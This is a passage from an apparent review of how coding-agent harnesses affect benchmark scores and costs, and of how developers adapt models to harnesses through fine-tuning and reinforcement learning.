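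With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode was the best harness, solving 27 of the 45 hard tasks in each of the two runs. Mini-swe-agent solved 21 and 20, which put it 14 percentage points behind on average. On the larger pool, the two were less than two points apart. Combining both sets of tasks gives OpenCode a lead of about three points, so quoting only the hard tasks would greatly exaggerate its advantage. The 14-point gap was also the largest of 21 such comparisons on the hard tasks, and the largest of many noisy gaps usually overstates the real difference.

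The effect of a model's settings can also depend on the harness. Turning off Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's reasoning lowered its score on the hard tasks by 11 points in mini-swe-agent but raised it by two to three points in the other two harnesses, though these small gains could be noise. Researchers who test the value of reasoning in only one harness could therefore reach different conclusions depending on which one they use.

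*Harness or Model?* (Arjmandi, 2026) reports a possible case of a harness helping a model on some tasks and hurting it on others. On 80 private tasks, Claude Opus 4.8 solved 48.8% in Anthropic's own harness and 50.0% in a neutral one, a difference of 1.25 points. But in Anthropic's harness it scored nine points lower on the 61 tasks taken from software projects and almost 24 points higher on the 19 from programming contests. Arjmandi chose this split after seeing the results, so the pattern needs another test. The overall gap for GPT-5.5 was also 1.25 points, in favour of OpenAI's harness.

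### Other direct comparisons

*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) tested Qwen 3.6 Plus and MiniMax M2.5 in three open-source harnesses on 50 command-line tasks, with each model attempting each task once per harness. Qwen scored between 48% and 50% depending on the harness, and MiniMax between 38% and 46%. MiniMax's eight-point gap between Goose and the other two harnesses is the only difference whose uncertainty interval doesn't clearly include zero.

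Vats and Golev did find that attempts failed in different ways depending on the harness. In Goose, most failures ended with the agent stopping before it had a solution. In OpenHands, agents more often submitted a wrong solution or ran out of turns, and in OpenCode they more often ran out of time. The pattern held for both models, so a harness may affect how an agent fails even when it has little effect on how often. However, some of the difference arises because OpenCode had no turn limit, while the other two stopped at 40 turns.

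The HarnessTax study, by Pan and colleagues at UC Berkeley and the company Arena, tested seven models in Claude Code, Codex and the minimal harness Pi. *A coding agent's harness can triple its cost* (Dickson, 2026) reports that the researchers ran 30 tasks from each of two benchmarks, with three attempts per task. *The Harness Margin Opportunity* (Tunguz, 2026) reports that none of the 42 comparisons between harnesses showed a statistically significant difference in success.

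With 30 tasks, that result is weak evidence that the harnesses are equally good. If reruns flip 13% of outcomes, as on Liu and Han's hard tasks, the gap between two harnesses has a standard error of about √(0.13/90), or 3.8 points, so a gap below about 7.5 points would usually not be statistically significant. The study makes a 20-point difference between these harnesses unlikely, but it could easily have missed a 5-point difference.

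Differences between harnesses were larger when the work was longer. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) built chains of 20 coding requests, each starting from the code the agent left after the previous one. An attempt succeeds if the final code passes all the hidden tests. Most of their experiments used mini-swe-agent, but they also ran four models in three other harnesses on 58 chains, with one attempt per chain. The table shows how many chains each combination of model and harness completed.

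| Model | mini-swe-agent | Codex | OpenHands | Pi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 39 | 31 | 34 | 35 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 32 | 28 | 32 | 23 |
| Kimi K3 | 30 | 27 | 28 | 22 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 32 | 15 | 22 | 24 |

No harness beat mini-swe-agent with any model. Cuadron and Gupta conclude that changing the harness doesn't help, but their results also show that it can hurt, since five of the 12 comparisons clearly favored mini-swe-agent. GLM-5.3-Flash's chain completion rate was 29 points lower in Codex than in mini-swe-agent. The model also broke previously passing tests in 36% to 62% of chains in the other harnesses, compared with 26% in mini-swe-agent.

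Long chains of requests may magnify a small difference between harnesses. If an agent fails 3% of requests and any failure spoils the chain, it completes 0.97²⁰, or 54%, of 20-request chains. At a failure rate of 5%, it completes only 36%, so a two-point gap on single requests becomes an 18-point gap on chains. Agents sometimes repair earlier mistakes, so real completion rates follow this formula only loosely.

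The comparison also measures all three alternatives against the same single mini-swe-agent run for each model, so a lucky run would make every alternative look worse. That could explain some of the smaller gaps, but probably not GLM-5.3-Flash's loss of 17 chains in Codex.

### When a spread measures the connection

*Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) compares harnesses built in the style of the open-source agent OpenClaw. Liu and Han report that its scores spanned 27.4 points across five harnesses running the same model. That spread is almost as wide as GLM-5.3-Flash's.

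To run on a benchmark, a harness needs an *adapter*, code that starts it in the right container, passes it the task and collects the finished patch in a form that the grader accepts. A harness designed as a personal assistant may not do all of this by default. One harness in *Claw-SWE-Bench* scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter and 73.4% with the full one, using the same model. That 54-point difference is about twice the spread between the five harnesses. If one harness has a slightly worse adapter than another, its score will understate what it could do for a user.

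Liu and Han had a smaller version of this problem because OpenCode downloads its search program the first time an agent needs it, and the download fails without web access. They installed the program in advance for their main results. Without it, OpenCode scored 11 points lower on the hard tasks with Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. A laboratory that only disconnected the container from the internet would have mistaken the effect of the missing program for a defect in the harness.

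Other large spreads may be mostly noise. Runta's *FrontierHarness Eval* tested Kimi K3 in 12 harness configurations, with 30 attempts in each. Scores ranged from 50.0% to 66.7%, a difference of five successes. Assuming the same 13% flip rate, a single score based on 30 attempts has a standard deviation of √(0.13/60), or about 4.7 points. The highest and lowest of 12 scores typically lie about 3.3 standard deviations apart, so 12 identical configurations would typically span about 15 points by chance. The observed spread of 16.7 points is only slightly larger, so the ranking is weak evidence that one harness is better than another.

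### What the harness does to the cost

Harnesses differ more clearly in cost. The table gives Liu and Han's average cost per attempt, calculated from the tokens each run used and the developer's list prices. The figures come from the first runs, except for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, whose figures combine two runs.

| Model and tasks | Claude Code | mini-swe-agent | OpenCode | Highest ÷ lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
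| GLM-5.3-Flash, hard (yuan) | 1.81 | 0.97 | 0.56 | 3.2 |
| HY4-Preview, hard (yuan) | 2.86 | 4.13 | 2.41 | 1.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, hard (yuan) | 0.98 | 1.02 | 0.66 | 1.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, pool (yuan) | 0.143 | 0.148 | 0.147 | 1.03 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, hard (dollars) | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 1.08 |

Over both runs, GLM-5.3-Flash succeeded in 41 of 90 attempts in Claude Code and 36 in OpenCode, and each solved task cost about three times as much in Claude Code. Unlike the score differences, the cost difference kept its direction when Liu and Han repeated the comparison, and the ratio rose to 4.0 in the second run.

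Part of the extra cost comes from text that the harness sends again at every step. With GLM-5.3-Flash, an average attempt in Claude Code took 88 steps. The instructions and tool descriptions take up 16,600 tokens at each step, which adds up to about 1.5 million of the 6.6 million input tokens per attempt. The same calculation for mini-swe-agent gives fewer than 70,000 tokens. Claude Code also appears to keep the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation and send it again.

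With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, mini-swe-agent had the shortest prompt but used the most tokens. It took 141 steps per attempt, compared with 104 for Claude Code, and the history grew with every step.

Other studies report larger cost ratios. Tunguz reports that in HarnessTax, the most expensive harness cost 1.1 to 5.1 times as much as the cheapest, depending on the model. *Prompt-Induced Waste in Coding Agents* (2026) found that each success cost 5 to 30 times as much in Claude Code as in Pi, at similar success rates. Claude Code used two to seven times as many turns as Pi, and about half of its tool calls ran tests, compared with 22% of Pi's.

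Some of these differences depend on how the harness connects to the model. Hosting companies charge much less for input that their servers have recently processed and stored in a *cache*. In a comparison by Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, the same job cost $0.08 in Pi and $1.86 in Claude Code, mostly because the host served much less of Claude Code's input from the cache. *harbor index*, a benchmark of hard agent tasks, also reports that open models cost far more in Claude Code for this reason. Switching hosts could shrink such a gap without changing the harness. In Liu and Han's runs, by contrast, nearly all the input came from the cache in every harness, and swapping the prices of two developers didn't change which harness cost most.

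The fortyfold difference in tokens per solved task that Vats and Golev report between Goose and OpenCode needs more caution. With Qwen, Goose reported about 28,000 tokens per solved task and solved about half the tasks, which works out to roughly 14,000 tokens per attempt, or about 750 per turn over 18 turns. That is implausibly low, because Goose puts a list of the project's files into the conversation at the start, and a harness normally resends the whole conversation every turn. Goose's total probably leaves out much of this repeated input. Vats and Golev mention differences in token accounting but still consider the ratio robust.

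Harnesses with similar pass rates can score differently under a token limit. In the first run of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the larger pool, all three harnesses scored about 83%. Liu and Han then counted an attempt as failed if it had produced more than about 7,900 tokens of output, the median across harnesses. Claude Code's score fell to 53.5%, OpenCode's to 49.2% and mini-swe-agent's to 33.7%. The models weren't told about this limit, so an agent given a real one might have worked differently. But the result suggests that a benchmark with a tight token limit could show a 20-point harness effect even if the same benchmark with a generous limit shows none.

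### Do stronger models depend less on the harness?

A weak model may need a harness to keep it from stopping early or repeating mistakes, while a strong one can manage without that help. If that were generally true, harness effects would shrink with each generation of models.

In the survey by Guo and colleagues, harness differences on SWE-bench Verified appear to shrink as models get stronger. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's published scores ranged from 33.6% to 53.6%, a spread of 20 points. Claude Sonnet 4's scores ranged from 64.9% to 72.4% in open-source harnesses, and the entries for Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 ranged from 73.2% to 77.6%.

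The first spread depends on one result, the 33.6% from a June 2024 entry, and at least some of the other entries used a newer version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Without that entry, the model's spread is 4.6 points, close to the 4.4 points for the Opus models. The Opus spread is also a poor measure of the harness's effect, because the lowest score comes from Opus 4 and the two higher ones from Opus 4.5. The survey therefore provides little evidence that harness differences shrink with stronger models.

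Its figures for Terminal-Bench 2.0 don't show one either. Among 20 models with results in at least three harnesses, the median spread was 13.6 points. The spread was 15.7 points for GPT-5, 18.4 for the newer Claude Opus 4.6, and 20.8 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. These are leaderboard entries, and developers may have adjusted settings unrelated to the harness.

Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, ran a controlled experiment comparing three harnesses on 139 of GAIA's questions, with three attempts at each. He registered his predictions before collecting the data, including that stronger models would show smaller differences between harnesses. The first harness used the simple react loop of reasoning and acting. The second had the model write a plan and then carry it out. The third used the same model as planner, actor and rater.

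A fault in the connection to Anthropic's web tool spoiled some of the Claude attempts, mostly in the two planning harnesses. The table shows the gap in points between each model's best and worst harness, first excluding the spoiled attempts and then, for the harder questions, counting them as wrong.

| Model | Level 1 (easier) | Level 2 (harder) | Level 2, spoiled attempts counted as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
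| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25 | 26 | 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 | 22 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 | 28 | 14 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 17 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4 | 6 | 6 |

The gap shrinks from the weakest Claude model to the strongest on the easier questions, as Starace had predicted, but not on the harder ones, where Opus has the largest gap if the spoiled attempts are left out. He concludes that the effect of the harness will not necessarily shrink as models improve.

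The 28-point figure is probably too high. It leaves out spoiled attempts, most of which came from the planning harnesses. If the fault struck more often on questions that needed many web pages, the planning harnesses were scored on an easier set of questions than the react loop. Counting the spoiled attempts as wrong instead understates the gap, so the true gap is probably between 14 and 28 points.

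The react loop also used a full web browser, while the other two used web search and had a text editor. Its low score with Opus may therefore reflect the browser rather than the lack of a plan. Starace also ran every model without extended reasoning. A model that can reason at length before acting may gain less from a harness that makes it plan.

A more recent comparison suggests the opposite. The software company Ramp tested models in their native harnesses and in a generic one with only a command line. *Smart models probably don't need their own harness* (micjm, 2026) compared the results with each model's score on a general ability index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. These are the three largest and three smallest losses.

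| Model | Ability index | Native harness | Generic harness | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 21 | 52.4% | 42.6% | −9.8 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 42 | 70.4% | 60.6% | −9.8 |
| Grok 4.7 | 35 | 64.4% | 55.4% | −9.0 |
| Muse Wonder | 41 | 58.6% | 57.8% | −0.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 62 | 73.4% | 73.0% | −0.4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 52 | 67.8% | 71.2% | +3.4 |

Across 13 models, those with a higher index tended to lose fewer points in the generic harness. The index accounts for 30% of the variation in the losses, with a p-value of 0.051. With so few models, one or two unusual results could produce or erase the trend. GPT-6.1 Terra and Muse Wonder have nearly the same index, but one lost almost ten points and the other less than one. The developer could matter more than the model's strength, since OpenAI's models had two of the three largest losses and Anthropic's had two of the three smallest.

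On CORE-Bench Hard, stronger models seem to gain more from a change of harness, though grading errors may account for part of this trend. Synopticon Research's *Harness Effect* (2026) reports that switching to Claude Code added 17.8 points for Claude Sonnet 4, 24.4 for Sonnet 4.5 and 35.6 for Opus 4.5. These scores come from the version of the benchmark with faulty grading, and Opus 4.5's gain shrank on the corrected tasks.

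Liu and Han cite a study by Ben Sghaier and colleagues (2026), who ran one model in 35 consecutive releases of the same harness. Later releases didn't score significantly higher but used nearly twice as many tokens. Liu and Han similarly ran Claude Opus 5 on the 45 hard tasks in two releases of Claude Code. It solved 34 in a year-old release and 35 or 36 in the current one. The old release cost less than half as much, partly because it didn't turn on extended reasoning by default. Both results suggest that months of work on an established harness may add little to a score, but they don't show that stronger models need less help, since each used a single model.

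### Near the top of the scale

Small differences between harnesses could also mean that the tasks have become too easy. *Same model, 5x the bill, depending on the harness* (Fuentes Leone, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 passed about 97% of attempts in all three harnesses in HarnessTax, so a better harness could have added at most about three percentage points.

Opus 5.5 came close to this limit in Liu and Han's experiment. Of the 391 tasks in the larger pool that it completed in all three harnesses, it solved 358 in every harness and 15 in none, so only the other 18 could show a difference between harnesses. Claude Code's two-point lead over mini-swe-agent meant 19 failures instead of 27, or about 30% fewer.

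Opus 5.5 may have had little room to improve even on the 45 hard tasks, of which it solved 36 to 38. In the first round of runs, which didn't include Opus 5.5, every configuration failed the same eight tasks. Some of these may be unfair or impossible, like the faulty tasks that OpenAI found in the same benchmark. If so, the practical maximum was not much above 37, and Opus 5.5 had already reached it. Its nearly equal scores with different harnesses are therefore weak evidence that strong models don't depend on the harness.

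Starace's results for Opus 4.7 also fit a limit of this kind. On the easier questions, the model scored 83% in the react loop, and the harness made little difference. On the harder ones, it scored 56% in the same loop, and the planning harnesses added at least 14 points. Both results come from the same model, so model strength can't explain why the gap changed.

But limited room for improvement doesn't fully explain the small differences between harnesses. In Liu and Han's study, weaker models solved only 25% to 60% of the hard tasks, yet most of their scores still differed little between harnesses. In Ramp's comparison, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 scored only around 70%, and their scores didn't drop measurably in the generic harness.

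On Cuadron and Gupta's chains, Opus 5.5 completed 67% in mini-swe-agent, so its score again had plenty of room to move. The other three harnesses lowered it by 7 to 14 points, but only the largest loss, in Codex, is clearly more than noise. Opus 5.5 was the strongest of the four models, and its average loss was greater than those of GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3.

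## How are models and harnesses fitted to each other during development?

In Ramp's tests, some models lost almost ten points when they moved from their developer's own harness to a generic one, while others lost nothing. Differences in training may explain part of this, since several developers now train their models to work through a particular harness. Developers also redesign the harness as the models change.

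### Learning from recorded sessions

A language model first learns to predict text from a huge collection of documents. It learns to work as an agent in later stages, together called *post-training*. In one of these stages, *supervised fine-tuning*, the developer collects recordings of agents at work and trains the model to reproduce the agent's side. The model learns the sound reasoning and successful fixes in these recordings, along with the tool names, argument formats and routines of the harness that produced them.

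The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes adding 1.3 billion tokens of sessions from OpenHands, OpenCode and mini-swe-agent to the training data for the Laguna coding models. The developers deliberately kept each harness's peculiarities, such as its way of compacting history or inserting reminders, and report that the variety helped the models generalise in internal evaluations.

Recordings can also contain help that the model won't have later. In the *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026), the KwaiKAT Team describes giving a coding model hints about what to inspect or check on tasks it had never solved, which raised its pass rate on them to about 20%. Rather than train on those sessions directly, the team kept each working patch and generated a new session that reached it from the original task without the hint. This was meant to keep the model from learning to rely on information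 it wouldn't have in use.

### How reinforcement learning rewards a convention

In *reinforcement learning*, the model learns from its own attempts. It works through a harness on tasks with automatic tests, and the training program adjusts its parameters so that the text it produced in successful attempts becomes more likely. A common method, called GRPO, compares several attempts at the same task. If attempt i earns reward rᵢ, its *advantage* is

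Aᵢ = (rᵢ − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes everything the model wrote in an attempt more likely if the attempt's advantage is positive, and less likely if it is negative. The basic method gives every step of an attempt the same advantage, so a good search command in a failed attempt is treated as a mistake.

Suppose a model attempts the kernS repair eight times in a harness that accepts edits in only one patch format. Three attempts find the fault and submit a correct edit in that format, earning a reward of 1. Two more find the same repair but write it in another format, which the harness rejects until they run out of turns. The last three misunderstand the bug. These five attempts all earn 0, so the mean reward is 0.375 and the standard deviation is 0.484. The advantages are

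successful attempts: (1 − 0.375) / 0.484 = +1.29

failed attempts: (0 − 0.375) / 0.484 = −0.77

Training therefore discourages the two correct repairs written in the wrong format as strongly as the three misdiagnoses. If the harness had accepted both formats, five attempts would have succeeded, the mean would have been 0.625, and the same two repairs would have had an advantage of +0.77 instead of −0.77.

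The advantages in each group add up to zero, so training does little to reinforce or discourage a habit that is equally common in successful and failed attempts. It strongly reinforces the patch format because that format separates success from failure on every task that needs an edit, while a fact about kernS helps on only a few. Once every attempt uses the required format, this reinforcement stops.

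*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) argues more generally that training through a different harness in effect produces a different agent, because the harness determines what text the model receives and which actions it can take.

GRPO compares each attempt's reward with the group's mean, so a model learns nothing from a group in which every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails. Xiaomi, which makes the MiMo models, runs 16 attempts at each task and discards such groups, according to its report *MiMo-V2.6* (2026). A harness can therefore affect which tasks a model learns from, because a task is discarded if the harness makes it impossible or does so much of the work that every attempt succeeds.

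Dividing by the standard deviation can also magnify trivial differences. Suppose all eight attempts repair kernS, but one leaves an item unfinished on the harness's to-do list and loses 0.01 of its reward. Its advantage is −2.65, more than three times the size of a complete failure's in the earlier example. Without the division, it would be about −0.009. Cursor, which makes a coding editor and trains its own models for it, also penalises unfinished to-do lists. According to its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the company leaves out the division because small differences in behaviour would otherwise count far too much when all the attempts are equally correct.

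The KwaiKAT Team chose a different method, PPO, partly because harnesses can make it hard to tell which training samples form a group. When a harness compacts its history or starts a subordinate agent, one session splits into several samples with different beginnings. PPO trains a second network, the critic, to estimate the expected reward at each point, so the training program can penalise one bad tool call without penalising the whole attempt.

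### Format, context and control flow

The KwaiKAT Team warns that a model trained in one fixed harness may learn to solve tasks only under that harness's conventions. It describes three forms of this overfitting:

- *Format overfitting* ties the model to one way of writing tool calls. When another harness expects a different form, more of the calls fail to parse.
- *Context-structure overfitting* ties it to one arrangement of the conversation. Its behaviour gets worse when a harness puts the history in a different order.
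- *Control-flow overfitting* makes it depend on the harness to tell it when to reflect and when to stop. In a harness without those prompts, it doesn't plan for itself.

The kernS example shows how the first form can arise. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026) produced that form experimentally in *The Interplay of Harness Design and Post-Training in LLM Agents*. They trained two small models, Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B, with three versions of a harness in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household jobs such as putting a plate on a coffee table. The plainest version gave each tool a one-line description. The middle version also listed the tools that would work at each step. The richest added full tool descriptions and information about what the agent was carrying.

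After training, the researchers changed the tools without changing what an agent could do with them. They merged 13 tools into five with new names, so that the call `Go(receptacle="drawer 1")` became `ReceptacleControl(action="navigate_to", target="drawer 1")`, and updated the prompt to describe the new tools. With the new tools, the 7B model trained with GRPO in the plainest harness succeeded on 2.7% of tasks. The same model without this training succeeded on 13.5%, so training had made it worse at using an unfamiliar interface.

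With a related training method called GiGPO, 81% of the model's calls in the plainest harness were invalid after the change. Many used plausible names, such as GoTo, that belonged to neither the old tools nor the new ones. The model had clearly learned more than a list of the old names, but it wasn't basing its calls on the new ones.

The model trained with GiGPO in the richest harness did much better. Nearly 96% of its calls had the correct form, although its success rate still fell from 86.9% to 69.6%. Kim and colleagues conclude that training with an informative harness makes a model more robust. This may be partly right, but the model also had the fuller descriptions during the test, which could explain some of its advantage.

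A harness added only after training helped much less than one present throughout. For the 7B model trained with GRPO, the difference was 20.7 points with the middle harness and 22.5 with the richest. Further training in the new harness recovered part of the difference. The 3B model trained with GiGPO in the plainest harness scored 67.6% when moved to the richest. After further training there with a fifth of the original budget, it scored 75.9%. A model trained in the richest harness from the start scored about 82%.

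Current large models may not suffer similar losses, because they have seen many more kinds of tools. The richer harnesses also take their lists of valid actions directly from the simulator, which isn't possible in a real software project. But the effect isn't limited to household tasks. The researchers found a similar drop in an online-shopping simulation, where a model trained in a plain harness fell from 54.7% to 33.5% after its tools changed.

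### What developers have disclosed

Cursor gives the most direct account. It built Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5, another developer's model, then trained it in the same harness that Cursor's customers use, with equivalent tools, to reduce the mismatch between training and use. The reinforcement learning included the harness's way of handling long jobs. When the conversation grows too long, Composer 2 writes a summary and continues from it, and the final reward applies to the summaries as well as the code. In Cursor's experiments, training the model to summarize this way led to fewer errors than prompting for a separate summary, and used far fewer tokens.

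Cursor also rewarded behaviour that has little to do with solving the task. During training, the model sometimes began to do everything through the terminal instead of using its other tools, and Cursor occasionally added rewards to correct such habits. Fan and colleagues found that a strong model could score better with the command line alone, so relying on the terminal may have been an efficient strategy. Cursor said it added these rewards to give programmers a good experience, and a model trained for that may rely on dedicated tools more than a benchmark requires.

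Laguna's developers likewise ran reinforcement learning in the harness they ship. They note that any change to the deployed harness also changes the model's training environment.

*Using GPT-5.3-Codex*, a guide for developers, strongly recommends OpenAI's own version of the apply_patch tool because the model "has been trained to excel at this diff format". OpenAI also trained the model to closely follow AGENTS.md files, which contain standing instructions that Codex finds and adds to the conversation in a set form. According to the guide, the model can reliably use dedicated file-reading tools in place of the terminal, but custom tools and semantic search need more tuning and experimentation. The guide covers an older model, and OpenAI's current models may be more flexible.

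Anthropic's *How tool use works* makes a similar claim about Claude. Anthropic publishes *schemas*, which define a tool's name and inputs, for running shell commands, editing files and a few other common operations. It calls these schemas "trained-in" because Claude was trained on thousands of successful sessions that used those exact definitions. Anthropic reports that Claude calls these tools more reliably, and recovers from errors better, than with custom tools that do the same job. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) says Claude Code is built on the same shell and editing tools.

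These two pages show that Claude trained with tools like Claude Code's core tools. They don't establish that Anthropic trained Claude inside the complete product, with its permission rules, reminders and subagents. Commentators often claim more than this. Breunig (2026), in *The Cost of Overfitting the Harness*, writes that the large labs are training their harness designs into their models. His evidence is mostly indirect, including one developer's trouble getting the behaviour he wanted from a GPT model in the open-source harness Pi. The inference is reasonable for OpenAI's patch format, where OpenAI confirms it, but the developer's trouble could equally have come from Pi's prompts.

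### Redesigning the harness for a new model

Developers also adjust the harness to the model, often by adding a component to make up for a weakness. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish long jobs too early as it approached the limit of its context window, so its engineers added resets to the harness that cleared the window and started afresh. Claude Opus 4.5 didn't have this tendency in the same harness, and the resets served no purpose. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* uses this case to argue that harnesses contain assumptions about what a model can't do, and that these assumptions go out of date.

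A better model can also make an existing component more valuable. On BrowseComp, a test of difficult web research, Sonnet 4.5 scored 43% no matter how much compaction Anthropic allowed. In the same setup, Opus 4.5 reached 68% and Opus 4.6 84%. An engineer who tested compaction only with Sonnet 4.5 might have removed it just before it became useful. Some of the gap between the models must come from general ability, but Sonnet's flat score suggests it gained little from its own summaries.

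Developers sometimes move a job from the harness to the model. When Anthropic let Opus 4.6 write code to filter tool outputs before they entered the conversation, the model's BrowseComp score rose from 45.3% to 61.6%. Anthropic recommends checking which parts of a harness are no longer needed each time a new model is introduced.

Such advice depends on the model. The smallest Nemotron in Fan and colleagues' experiment solved almost twice as many tasks when the harness made it write a plan. But OpenAI tells developers who move to GPT-5.3-Codex to remove any instruction to announce a plan or give status updates, because these can make the model stop before it has finished. OpenAI based its recommended prompt on the default for an earlier Codex model and improved it against internal tests. A company may therefore have adjusted the model to the tools and the prompt to the model before it publishes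 a score in its native harness. A third-party harness with an older prompt is at a disadvantage even if the model has learned nothing specific to the Codex harness.

Anthropic has tried to make these revisions easier with its Managed Agents service, which separates the loop that calls the model from the container where code runs and from the session log. Engineers can then replace the loop for a new model and leave the rest in place.

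### Training the two together

Engineers usually alternate between changing the model and changing the harness, keeping one fixed while they change the other. *Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model* (Tang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) changes both within a single training run. Its method, HarnessAdapt-RL, starts with the model Qwen3.5-9B in the harness mini-swe-agent. A stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, looks for recurring problems in the agent's recent attempts and proposes new tools or *hooks*, which are messages that the harness sends in particular situations.

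The researchers then run the old and new harnesses on the same tasks. They measure the pass rate and the *trainable rate*, the share of attempts that can be used for training. Groups of attempts that all succeed or all fail provide no training signal. The researchers accept a proposal only if it raises one rate without lowering the other. They rejected a hook that prompted the agent to compare its patch with the task because it raised the pass rate by 2.7% in relative terms but cut the trainable rate by 7.0%. After each round, the model trains in whichever harness was selected.

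Late in training, the model began to test its repairs less often, although the harness had a testing tool and sent reminders. In response, GPT-5.6 Sol changed the tool that prepares the final patch so that it ran the related tests automatically, and added a hook that reported failures. The model therefore didn't have to relearn the habit of running tests itself.

Tang and colleagues tested how much the finished model depends on its harness by running it with and without the evolved tools and hooks. They did the same with a model trained only in the base harness. Both models received written advice on repair strategies during training but not during the tests. The table shows their pass rates.

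| Training harness | Test harness | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Multilingual | SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Base | 52.2% | 28.0% | 34.6% |
| Base | Evolved | 54.2% | 33.3% | 36.9% |
| Evolving | Base | 52.8% | 29.6% | 35.0% |
| Evolving | Evolved | 57.6% | 37.3% | 39.7% |

Removing the evolved tools and hooks lowered the jointly trained model's scores on the three benchmarks by 4.8, 7.7 and 4.7 points. Part of each drop comes from losing useful tools, since the same tools added 2.0, 5.3 and 2.3 points for the model that had never trained with them. This accounts for most of the 7.7-point drop on the Multilingual benchmark. The remaining 2.4 to 2.8 points on each benchmark are the extra benefit of having trained with the tools, which is an interaction in the sense used earlier. The interaction is statistically significant when the three benchmarks are combined, but the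 researchers trained each model only once, and a second training run might give a different figure.

The jointly trained model also did at least as well in the base harness as the model trained there, so training with the new tools apparently didn't make it worse with the old ones. However, the evolved harness extended mini-swe-agent and still included its command line, so this wasn't a test in an unrelated harness.

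The model and harness also don't have to develop together. When the researchers trained a fresh copy of Qwen3.5-9B in the finished harness, it scored within a point of the original on all three benchmarks. A harness designed with the untrained model did 1.6 to 5.3 points worse. Training seems to have helped mainly by exposing problems that hadn't shown up with the untrained model.

Advice worked differently from tools. Some training used explanations written for each task, which described a suitable repair strategy and why it applied but gave no code. These improved the model even after the researchers removed them. A bank of general repair advice brought no consistent improvement. Hints that nearly gave the answer raised success during training, but a model trained with them scored 45.4% on SWE-bench Verified without them, below the 47.8% of a model trained with no hints. The hints had let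 the model skip finding the faulty code, which it had to do itself once they were removed.

### Training in many harnesses

A model trained in only one harness may learn that harness's conventions, and a natural remedy is to vary the harness during training. The KwaiKAT Team varies the form of tool calls, the handling of history and the amount of planning the harness imposes. It also renames tools, rearranges their inputs and injects faults such as missing packages and truncated outputs. The team trains its model in mini-swe-agent, which gives a clear record of the model's decisions, and in more complex products, including Claude Code, Codex and OpenHands, which are closer to what customers use.

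The team's headline scores can't show how well this works, because they all come from Claude Code, one of the harnesses the model trained in.

Xiaomi built *mini-harnesses* for this purpose instead of using finished products such as Codex. The mini-harnesses share a minimal loop and have interchangeable prompts, tools and ways of managing context, which Xiaomi combines into different harnesses for coding, office work, visual design and security tasks. According to *MiMo-V2.6*, finished products give the model rules and instructions that the reward doesn't measure. A model can get full reward while ignoring them, and so may learn that instructions don't matter. The parts of a finished product are also hard to change one at a time.

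Bai, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Scaling for Generalizable Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, tested this idea under controlled conditions. They divided a harness into five parts (system prompt, tool interface, observation format, context management and workflow) and wrote three versions of each. This gave 3⁵ = 243 possible harnesses, far too many to train in. They wanted a smaller set in which every pair of versions from different parts appeared equally often. Any two parts have nine such pairs, so the number of harnesses must be a multiple of nine. A general bound for such designs also requires at least 1 + 5 × (3 − 1) = 11 harnesses, so the smallest possible set is 18.

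They then trained two Qwen3 models on office-style agent tasks, either in one harness or across the 18, for the same number of training steps. They ran the final test in Claude Code, which neither version had used in training. The table shows pass rates averaged over three benchmarks.

| Model and training method | Untrained | Trained in one harness | Trained in 18 harnesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 24.5% | 28.6% | 37.2% |
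| Qwen3-4B, PPO | 24.5% | 32.7% | 35.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, GRPO | 32.0% | 35.4% | 41.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, PPO | 32.0% | 36.4% | 42.6% |

Training in 18 harnesses added between 2.5 and 8.7 points over training in one. Training in a single harness still helped on average, so most of the models had learned something that carried over to Claude Code, but it didn't help on every benchmark. After GRPO training in one harness, the larger model scored 50.3% on PinchBench, slightly below the 51.5% it scored before training. The version trained in 18 harnesses scored 59.8%.

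Bai and colleagues also report that their varied training beat training in OpenClaw, a single complex product. This fits Xiaomi's preference for small, adjustable harnesses, but it compares many simple harnesses with one complex one. Training in several complex products, as the KwaiKAT Team did, might work as well. The Claude Code scores also don't show whether a model loses a point or two in its developer's own harness because it spent training time on 17 others, which would matter to a company that ships only one.

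### Should a model be fitted to its harness?

One argument for fitting a model to a harness is that customers use the two together. A Cursor customer who selects Composer 2 gets the model in Cursor's harness, and gains nothing from the model's ability to work in OpenCode. Training in the real harness lets the model practise the tasks it will do there, including writing summaries that it can later work from. Kim and colleagues add that a company with one fixed workflow may be able to train a small model for it and run that model far more cheaply than a general model from a leading laboratory.

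Breunig calls such a model an appliance, and accepts that many businesses would choose one because it is reliable. But he worries that they would be locked in. If a model works best with its developer's tools, independent harnesses lose value, and a customer who wants to change one part may have to change everything. Customers have been able to retrain a model to suit their own software, but he notes that OpenAI is winding down the service that allows this.

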